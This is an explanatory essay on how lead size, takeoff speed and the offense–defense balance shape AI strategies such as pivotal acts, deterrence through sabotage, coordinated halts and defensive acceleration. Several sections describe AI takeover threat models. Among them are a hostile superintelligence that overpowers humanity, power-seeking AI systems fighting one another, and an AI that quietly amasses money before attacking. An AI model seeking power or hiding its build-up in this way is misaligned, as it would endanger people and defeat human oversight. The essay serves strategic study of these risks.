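# How lead size, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance shape the choice of AI strategy

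## What are the three variables, and which strategies depend on them?

Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. The most ambitious goal is superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". People who expect such systems tend to worry about similar disasters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists loss of human control, misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian regime. People agree much less on what to do. Some want one project to take the lead and keep it, some want governments to stop everyone from building such systems, some want to threaten rivals' data centers, and some want to fund defenses and spread them as widely as possible.

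Much of this disagreement comes from different guesses about three variables: lead (how far ahead the front-runner is), takeoff speed (how quickly AI improves once it does much of the AI research), and offense–defense balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI).

### Lead

A lead is how far the front-running AI project is ahead of its nearest rival. It is usually measured in time, as the number of months the rival takes to reach the same level after the leader does. It can also be measured in capability, such as a difference in test scores, and one measure can change while the other stays the same. Similarly, two cyclists who stay one minute apart are separated by 250 meters on a steep climb at 15 kilometers an hour, but by a full kilometer on a descent at 60 kilometers an hour.

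The research group Epoch AI publishes figures of both kinds, using an index that combines many measurements of a model's ability into one score. It finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. A six-month lead therefore equals about 7 points at the faster pace and 3 at the slower one.

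The conversion between months and points is rough. According to Epoch AI, since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, four months should come to fewer than 5 points. Perhaps the frontier sped up in 2026, or perhaps the uneven timing of releases distorts one of the averages. Labs release models every few weeks or months, so a rival's model almost never has exactly the same score as an earlier leading model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the delay anyway. One can compare the trailing model with the next frontier model above it, which understates the delay, or with the next one below it, which overstates the delay.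 The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines through both sets of scores and measure the time between the lines.

The size of a lead also depends on whether we compare countries or companies. In Epoch AI's data, which run to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. American companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 three weeks later, with widely overlapping margins of error, while the strongest Chinese models scored about 145. So a country can be more than half a year ahead even when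 none of its companies is clearly ahead of its domestic competitors. A company that pauses for three months to do safety work may therefore fall behind a domestic competitor while the country keeps its lead. These scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that the labs keep to themselves.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Automated AI R&D might make this quick. AI systems would do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, which would then do the next round of research faster.

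The simplest way to measure takeoff speed is in calendar time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Usage has changed since then. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, counts a takeoff of months to years as slow, so giving a length of time is safer than just saying "fast" or "slow". Some forecasters prefer to measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year.

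Takeoff speed affects how much people can do in response, much like the speed of a flood. If a river takes a week to rise, a town can fill sandbags and move people out, but if it takes an hour, the town has to rely on whatever it built beforehand.

Speed is easy to confuse with continuity, which is whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps. *Takeoff*, a section of an AI safety textbook, treats continuity as a measure of how surprising the growth is. Growth can be very fast and still follow a predictable curve, with capabilities doubling in a year, then in a month, then in a week. It can also be slow overall but include sudden jumps. Computer chips improved along a fairly steady trend for decades, whereas nuclear weapons were an abrupt jump in explosive power.

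*Slow takeoff is a terrible term*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces some of the confusion between speed and continuity to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who popularized "slow takeoff" for a smooth takeoff and also happened to expect it later. The post suggests that a smooth takeoff might even be quicker in calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI at each stage is already helping to build the next. The distinction matters when choosing a strategy because speed determines how long institutions have to respond, while continuity determines how much warning they get.

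### Offense–defense balance

The offense–defense balance describes whether attacking is cheaper and more reliable than defending at a given level of technology and spending. It has no standard unit. The closest measure is how much a defender must spend to cancel one dollar of attack, together with the share of attacks that still get through. For example, sending a million junk emails costs almost nothing, and for years this favored the sender. Better filters then shifted the balance toward defense, so most junk email now goes unread even though the senders' aims haven't changed.

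The offense–defense balance differs between fields. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. Nuclear weapons also favor the attacker, but they require scarce material and a large industrial effort, so governments have managed to keep the number of nuclear states small. Missile submarines have so far been easier to hide than to find. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. A decade would then produce a century's worth of research. Before the last of the newest class of American submarines first went to sea, the class would face sensors that would otherwise have arrived well after the end of its planned service life. Because an attacker chooses where to strike, one badly defended field may matter more than the average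 balance across all fields.

### What one actor could do with an advantage

A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Pimpale defines it in a way that is easier to test, as the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than the actor's own while it carries on developing. Political will matters because an actor may hold back from using its superiority. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the Soviet Union had little means of retaliating against an atomic attack, some senior American officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill.

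Readers of KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether the American position at that time was decisive. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its small stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might have overrun the rest of Europe. The answer depends as much on the other side's means as on the leader's. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online wiki, adds that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

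Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can subdue its adversaries in most ways, but their nuclear deterrent still works. Only a strategic monopoly, which also removes that deterrent, amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

A pivotal act is a single action by one actor that ends the danger of others building uncontrolled superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, coined the term. In the standard example, a project uses its own advanced AI to destroy the specialized chips that every other project needs. An action that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent is not pivotal, though it may be well worth taking. By Pimpale's test, an actor that can carry out a pivotal act and keep developing very nearly has a decisive strategic advantage.

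A pivotal process reaches the same end through a series of steps by many actors, none of whom takes control. Andrew Critch introduced the distinction in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), using the example of a worldwide "immune system" against dangerous AI that includes devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the whole system on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it in their own jurisdictions, even if the resulting hardware were identical.

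### The six camps

Most proposals belong to one of six camps, and each of them is in effect a bet on the three variables.

Unilateral intervention means that one project carries out a pivotal act. It is a response to the possibility that a dangerous rival will appear soon after the leader, with weapons that no defense can stop. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this strategy in 2022, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, now favors an international halt.

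Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the most prominent advocate of building a lead and then using up part of it. *Situational Awareness* (2024) urges the United States to get ahead of China and guard its secrets, partly so that it can slow down for safety work at the critical moment. This strategy depends on how long the lead is compared with the time the safety work takes.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. This works only if a state that is behind can notice the bid and stop it in time, so takeoff must not be too fast, and data centers must be easier to damage than to protect.

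Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coordinated halt, in which countries jointly enforce a stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, having prepared the legal and technical means in advance. They ask whether any lead could be long enough for the research needed to proceed safely, which might take decades.

Under a verified slowdown, AI would advance at a capped pace that each party to an agreement can check. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls a strong international agreement of roughly this kind "Plan A". Supporters of this strategy treat takeoff speed as something governments might choose, while most other camps try to forecast it.

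Distributed resilience relies on many separate institutions that can withstand AI-enabled harm and recover from it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that favor the defender. Of the strategies, distributed resilience depends the most on the offense–defense balance, and it also needs a takeoff slow enough for the defenses to spread.

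### Why the variables go together

The effect of each variable depends on the other two, so it helps to have a word, regime, for a particular combination of all three. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If AI improves slowly and defenses are strong, the rival has what the leader had half a year ago. The rival may lose some export orders, but the leader cannot disarm anybody with that lead. If AI instead packs ten years of research into one and attack is easy, the same six months amount to five years of progress, and the rival may face weapons it has never seen and cannot stop. If only one of the two conditions changes, the outcome is harder to predict. Five years of progress might give the leader little advantage against good defenses, and a slow takeoff with easy attack could leave both sides able to hurt each other badly.

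Pruet and colleagues consider a similar contrast for a country that is behind and must decide whether to attack its rival's AI program or wait. When the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the country loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. When they arrive abruptly, so that a small lead may be decisive, waiting could be worse for it than a war, and it has a stronger reason to strike first. What they call "spiky AI" falls between the two cases. It has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and a lead might matter a great deal in one field and hardly at all in another. Beliefs also matter, because a state that thinks it has time to respond is less likely to strike first, even if it is wrong.

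## How do lead, speed and balance affect one another?

### From months to capability

The capability gap from a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability multiplies by a factor g every month, a leader who is L months ahead has systems g^L times as capable as the rival's. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader's systems about 3.2 times (√10) as capable if effective capability grows tenfold a year, and a million times (10^6) as capable if it grows tenfold a month.

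"Capability" in calculations like these usually means effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A million times the effective compute doesn't make an AI a million times as useful. Tom Davidson, who wrote *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) for the research organization Forethought, tried to convert effective compute into usefulness in a LessWrong discussion of the essay. He estimated that a six-month lead would mean about a millionfold gap in effective compute at the pace of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI R&D leads to superintelligence within a year or so. That might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. These are guesses, but Davidson thinks even this reduced advantage is much bigger than any the United States has had over China in the last 70 years.

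Growth may also speed up. A six-month lead then produces a bigger gap each month, because the gap equals whatever the leader has gained in the latest six months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists this among the dangers of AI that improves itself, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The paper also argues that accelerating growth would probably end once developers can no longer shorten the time needed to build each new generation of AI.

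When progress slows, the gap closes again. A follower six months behind reaches the same plateau six months later, and Davidson expects it to have roughly equal AI from then on. A huge gap may therefore be temporary, and the leader has to use it to gain a lasting advantage before it closes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks a leader could do this. He suggested in the same discussion that a leader might own more than half of the world's useful machinery before the follower caught up. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether factories and robots could multiply that quickly.

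### Can the leader stay six months ahead?

So far the lead has stayed at six months, but followers copy the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader might stay ahead even in a gradual takeoff, one resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Over the past few centuries, he thought, a 30-year technological lead would several times have been enough to conquer the rest of the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, the newer ones would win unless they ran out of ammunition. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years, and technology companies quite often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that some project would be able to gain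 a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff.

Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its new machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to do better, partly because an entire economy leaks more than one company does, and partly because people would still leak and spy at human speed while research accelerated. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb.

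Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew his earlier argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. Once the rival gains 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months, and it needs 300 to stay three years ahead.

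A leader that makes all its own discoveries gets those extra ideas automatically, because its own research speeds up too. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. If the leader instead makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

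Kokotajlo still believes that shorter leads are enough in a faster world, but he no longer claims that a leader could easily keep one. When a reader asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the number of secret ideas instead of the time lead, he replied that it might. If it does, he retracted too much, since the leader's stock of secret ideas never shrinks in his example. If the outcome of a war depends on how outdated the loser's equipment is, he was right to retract the claim. In either case, much depends on the leader's share of all progress. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

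How quickly followers can copy the leader is also disputed. In their 2025 exchange, Kokotajlo argued that German engineers who take apart an American robot will need months or years to understand it, however fast the Americans are inventing. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because the copier starts with clues. But Davidson was assuming that both sides had similar AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader had superintelligence. A follower whose AI was six months behind would copy faster than people can today but more slowly than the leader did research, and its copy would probably be obsolete by the time it worked. So a fast takeoff makes copying less useful if the follower can't use the leader's best AI.

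A competitor might be able to overtake the leader by using the leader's own models. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train a GPT-9 and take the lead, without having paid to develop the earlier models. This works only if OpenAI sells access to GPT-8 and can't stop customers from using it this way. Kokotajlo expects a leader to keep its best systems in-house and sell the second-best, which protects the lead but gives up some revenue.

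### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

The two cars represent research alone. A country that is ahead in AI may also earn more money, which it can spend on chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, models what happens when these effects combine. A decisive economic advantage is an early lead that reinforces itself, so that the gap in income keeps widening and nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance in time to matter.

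The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI technology is, how widely their economies deploy it, and how much hardware they have accumulated. Some versions add a fourth for other capital, such as factories. Better technology encourages wider deployment, and experience from deployment improves the technology. Both raise income, which pays for the hardware that allows more deployment. Meanwhile, the follower copies technology, the leader's market fills up, and rivals build their own chip plants.

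In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Once the initial head start has faded, two equations describe what happens each year (the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality):

change in technology gap = −a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap

Here a and d are the rates at which copying and catching up would close each gap on their own. With a at 0.14, for instance, the technology gap would halve in about five years. For the feedback, b measures how much deployment improves technology, and c measures how much improved technology increases deployment. The follower catches up if a + d is positive and a × d is larger than b × c. If a × d is smaller than b × c, even a tiny lead grows without limit.

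Sytsma illustrates this with several invented cases. In one, AI research stalls, with a and d both at 0.25, b at 0.05 and c at 0.1. Catching up (0.0625) outweighs feedback (0.005), and the two economies converge. In another, a and d are 0.2 while b and c are both 0.9. Feedback (0.81) far outweighs catching up (0.04), and the leader pulls away, even though leaks of its technology alone would halve the gap every three and a half years. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

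In an intelligence explosion, better AI directly speeds up the leader's AI research. This makes the parameter a negative, so the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma allows values as low as −0.5. To get −0.5, he starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, assumes that automated AI R&D makes this four times as fast, and assumes that only an eighth of the extra progress turns into a lasting gap in overall technology. No direct evidence supports the one-eighth fraction, and the result is proportional to it.

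A shortage of hardware changes the condition, because the leader can't deploy more AI than its chips can run. The follower now catches up if a × (h − m) is larger than b × m, where h is the rate at which the hardware gap closes and m is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware. In a case that Sytsma calls a stable gap, a and h are 0.15, m is 0.05 and b is 0.2. The follower catches up, but slowly, because 0.015 is only slightly larger than 0.01, and the gap takes about 30 years to halve. With plentiful hardware, the leader would pull away in this case, so the shortage helps the follower. But if the leader doubles m to 0.1 by investing more of its income in chips, feedback outweighs catching up, 0.02 to 0.0075, and the leader pulls away. The shortage then protects the leader, because it can afford to add chips faster than the follower can.

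Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each with random ones. The economies were converging in about a fifth of them. Between 39 and 62 percent of the simulations ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's, depending on the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. When investment adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 percent, but the share that converged stayed near 20 percent. In this model, a longer head start makes the eventual gap larger but doesn't determine whether it widens or closes. This follows from the model's linear equations, and might not hold if followers tried harder as they fell further behind.

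These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew the value of a evenly from a range that was about five-eighths negative, which built an intelligence explosion into most of the simulations. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Roughly three-quarters of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the others. That contrast is more informative than the overall total. In the model, whether a lead lasts depends far more on takeoff dynamics than on the size of the lead.

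The hundredfold gap took a median of about 10 years to appear with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model leaves out alliances, third countries and loss of control over AI, and assumes that AI can replace human labor completely. It also measures income, which isn't the same as military power.

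### What speed does to defense

Research produces both new attacks and new defenses, so faster research doesn't necessarily favor either. But slow installation gives attackers an edge, because an attacker needs only one working tool, while a defense may have to reach every hospital, bank and water company. Suppose a new kind of cyberattack appears every two years, and everyone needs six months to install the fix. Attackers have an opening a quarter of the time. If research becomes ten times faster and installation doesn't, a new attack appears about every ten weeks, and defenders are still installing fixes for two or three attacks at any given moment. They could be much less safe even if they were as good at inventing fixes as before.

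The people who would have to install such defenses expect delays. Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security leaders, who often named adoption as the deciding factor in what AI does for a military. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared an organization that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Physical defenses can take even longer. Sytsma bases the speed of hardware catch-up on figures that include 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. At that pace, several decades' worth of new weapons might arrive before a chip plant begun at the start could open.

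A faster takeoff also reduces the chance to learn from small accidents. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if each new model is much more capable than the last, society never experiences the milder harms that models in between would have caused.

There are exceptions. A company that can update a billion phones overnight doesn't have to wait for each owner to install the update, and AI might eventually do much of the installing itself. A leader can also give defenders its new tools before rivals have anything comparable, so a longer lead gives them more time to prepare. But this works only if the lead lasts longer than the installation takes, and a fast takeoff doesn't lengthen the lead.

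### What a capability gap is worth

The offense–defense balance in turn determines what the leader can do with a capability gap. Even a millionfold gap may not be decisive while the rival's missile submarines stay hidden, and a much smaller one could be if AI learns to find them. (Whether superior intelligence can make up for having fewer soldiers, factories and chips is a separate argument.)

The value of a gap may also jump instead of rising steadily. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap, a move that looks good at first and turns out badly only several decisions later. If it goes wrong at the tenth step, an AI that plans eight steps ahead walks into it and one that plans 12 avoids it. Planning nine steps ahead instead of eight would not help the first AI, but planning ten would let it avoid the trap.

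The offense–defense balance also affects the lead. When attack is easier than defense in cybersecurity, a follower can steal the leader's models, and a lead of many months may disappear in a day. Kokotajlo expects theft to become harder as a takeoff proceeds, because AI systems would replace the human researchers who might talk to spies, and the leader's defenses would improve faster than the follower's attacks. But Pruet and colleagues note that a follower with sufficiently good AI could rediscover technical secrets without stealing them. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication on the internet, and kept it secret for years before outsiders worked it out on their own. With AI, outsiders might rediscover such secrets much sooner.

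### Choices that change the variables

Governments and companies can change all three variables, often without meaning to. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Selling access to a model also helps competitors, who can train their own models on its outputs. A company can lengthen its lead by publishing and selling less, but it may lose customers to competitors.

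Export controls on AI chips are meant to lengthen a lead by slowing the follower down. Davidson thinks extending these controls is the most likely way for one group of countries to outgrow the rest, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. But he also sees strong pressure in the other direction, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies will therefore earn the most by helping foreigners build things, and the know-how will spread along with the products.

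Sytsma's simulations suggest that the value of such controls depends on takeoff speed. In the simulations, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware, starting when the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest version of these controls prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of the cases with one. Acting earlier raised the success rate with an intelligence explosion to about 25 percent. For a government that waits for proof that its rival is pulling away, controls may therefore work only if the takeoff is slow.

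Secrecy can lengthen a lead but also tilt the balance toward offense. If the leader keeps its best AI to itself, hospitals and power companies can't use it to find their own weaknesses. Rivals may also fear the worst about what they can't see, and Pruet and colleagues warn that discoveries made inside a small data center could be essentially invisible from outside. Resilience might ease some of that fear. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blame the race partly on the belief that the winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy borrows from the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If countries can ride out a rival's head start, they gain less from being first and have less reason to rush.

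Takeoff speed is partly a choice too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions monthly limits on capability growth and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. If capability grew tenfold a month, a leader six months ahead would have AI a million times as capable as its rival's. If such a limit held growth to tenfold a year, the same six-month lead would make its AI about three times as capable.

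## When would one actor's decisive intervention make sense?

People who defend a pivotal act seldom call it a good plan. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), understood their argument to be that it is a very bad plan but every other plan is even worse. Whether the alternatives are worse depends on the size of the lead, the takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance.

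### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

The best-known version of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to do almost anything people can.) The relevant points amount to four premises:

1. The leader has a sufficient lead. For a while after one project can build dangerously powerful AI, few others can. In a 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky guessed that this period would last between three months and two years, and only if a lot of other things went well.
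2. Takeoff is fast. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, passed everything humans knew about the game in about a day. Yudkowsky sees no reason why AI should slow down near human level in other fields, or leave people time to react.
3. Nobody can beat a hostile superintelligence once it exists. It would soon stop needing human help, and Yudkowsky thinks that losing to it could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.
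4. The rivals won't all stop. Suitable chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, so two years after one project can destroy the world, five others can too. If the most powerful developers all hold back, weaker ones get there later, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

If all four are true, someone has to stop the leader's rivals before any of them builds a hostile superintelligence, and only the leader can. Building a safe AI isn't enough if it does nothing about the rivals. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is also safe, but building one doesn't stop another lab from destroying the world six months later.

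The argument for decisive intervention depends on every premise. Without a lead, the front-runner can't act in time. In a slow takeoff, governments might respond by ordinary means. If people could defeat a hostile superintelligence, they might survive a careless rival. If the rivals were willing to stop, nobody would have to force them. The argument also fails if the lead is too long, because a project 20 years ahead has no reason to hurry. The rivals must therefore be far enough behind that they can't resist but close enough to become dangerous soon.

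### When is an attacker unbeatable?

Eli Tyre, a writer on LessWrong, has tried to state more exactly what kind of conflict would make a pivotal act necessary. Tyre's condition has two parts, and both must hold:

- Conflict between powerful AI systems settles on a method of attack that either favors offense or favors intelligence over material resources.
- Someone can develop that method cheaply or quietly.

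If the method doesn't favor offense, the leader can build defenses against it and has no need to strike first.

To explain the difference between intelligence and material resources, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting each other with fleets of drones. One scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and the other 150, and the less intelligent AI needs extra drones to make the fight even. If it needs 10 percent more, resources count for a lot, and humanity could hold out against a smarter opponent for some time because it would start with nearly all the world's factories and weapons. If it needs a thousand times more, even a slightly smarter AI could beat a much larger fleet.

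A hostile AI would still be dangerous in a world that favors resources. It could spend months or years making money on the stock market or selling better products, and attack only when it was both smarter and richer. But the delay would give people more time to notice and respond.

The second part of the condition matters because governments can sometimes limit the spread of a weapon that they can't defend against, as they have with nuclear weapons. If anybody could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, no treaty would keep such bombs rare. For weapons that are both cheap and hard to stop, Tyre sees no remedy except preventing their development. (Tyre expects such weapons to turn up sooner or later.)

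The need for a pivotal act and the means to carry it out tend to appear together, because the same conditions that make a rival's AI dangerous also allow the leader to intervene. If defense were easier than attack everywhere, people could survive a hostile AI, and the leader's rivals could protect their data centers against the leader.

### What if many projects are almost level?

Suppose a dozen projects are within a few weeks of one another. The premise of a sufficient lead then looks false, since the leader could hardly disarm 11 others in that time. If Tyre's condition is also false, the premise of an unbeatable attacker is false too. Many reasonably trustworthy AI systems could then defend the world together against the strongest one, as long as it wasn't too far ahead of them and they didn't conspire with it.

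However, small leads alone don't remove the danger. If conflict strongly favors intelligence, a lead of a few weeks might be enough to win. If conflict favors offense and the weapons are cheap, any of the 12 systems could kill everyone. In that case, there would still be a reason to intervene, but perhaps no actor could do it.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of how long a lead has to be. It describes AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the arithmetic is the same for a project that uses its AI to disarm its rivals. The leader succeeds if

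attack time < lead + defense time

Suppose an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defense takes eight. If the leader is one day ahead, its rival finishes its defense on day nine and the attack on day ten fails. If the leader is three days ahead, the rival finishes on day 11, too late to stop the attack. When attacks are slow and defenses quick, even a considerable lead may not help. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes about twice as long as the lead and ten times as long as a defense, and the leader has only a 0.3 percent chance of success.

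Takeoff speed doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes that every project takes equally long to go through takeoff, so the time cancels out. But a faster takeoff can still affect the result by shortening the preparations. If an attack takes 100 days to prepare and a defense takes 80, a ten-day lead is too short for the leader to win. If faster AI cuts those times to ten and eight days while the lead stays at ten, the leader wins easily. Having more competitors makes the leader less likely to win, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind.

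Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather see several AI systems survive than one. Suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it will be on humanity's side. If a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will be, and people may be able to join a coalition with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that people could also die in a long war between the systems. Their preference makes sense if the friendly tenth can protect people from the rest. But if Tyre's condition holds, a single hostile system may be enough to kill everyone, and the number of friendly systems would hardly matter.

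Paul Christiano expects the projects to be fairly close together. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he predicts that before any AI can easily overpower humanity, slightly weaker systems will already have transformed human research or caused disasters. No single act would then have to be pivotal, because trustworthy systems could reduce the danger gradually by helping with safety research, producing convincing evidence of the risks, and taking opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. Christiano still thinks takeoff could be fast, and that AI could go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable in a few years, or even months. He and Yudkowsky disagree less about speed than about whether one system will suddenly be far ahead of everything before it.

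### Critch's case against planning to use force

Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he rejects the conclusion that the first project to build a safe AGI should shut down the others by force. He argues that merely planning to do this causes harm, possibly for years before anyone has the technology.

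A project that plans to intervene decisively on its own has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with them. As the project grows, its members will know each other less well, and they may start to suspect colleagues of disloyalty for expressing ordinary opinions. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to be nervous about such employees, because people willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also steal their own company's AI.

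If the project acquires a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and they may do something rash. Meanwhile, the competitors will hear about the plan from people who change jobs. Fearing for their own safety, they will hurry to develop the technology first, which may shorten the lead that the plan depends on.

Christiano points out that an AI lab powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could use the same power to dictate any other policy. Governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

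The historical evidence that such plans provoke rivals is thin. Wei Dai blames the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) plan, around 2013, to build a world-altering friendly AI for predictably inspiring DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Byrnes doubts that the plan itself had much effect, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach and probably didn't expect MIRI to succeed. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may have done more to speed up the race, but he could have given those talks without planning to build anything.

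Critch would like AI companies to get help from outsiders. Before a company builds AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential people who had thought them impossible. These people can then help bring in regulation. Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan how. He admits that a process with many participants is harder to coordinate, but he considers it safer and more practical because it changes the world piece by piece and doesn't alarm everyone at once.

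One reader replied that calling something the United Nations' job is no use without a way to convince the organization to care. Since then, Critch's position has become somewhat stronger. In 2023, MIRI made an international halt one of its main objectives, partly because policymakers were discussing extinction risk much more, which made meaningful regulation seem more likely. A halt that many governments agreed on and enforced together would be a pivotal process.

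### Are processes fast enough?

Yudkowsky's first objection to Critch's "immune system" was that it sounded harmless only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. A process shared among many institutions can require as much coercion as a pivotal act.

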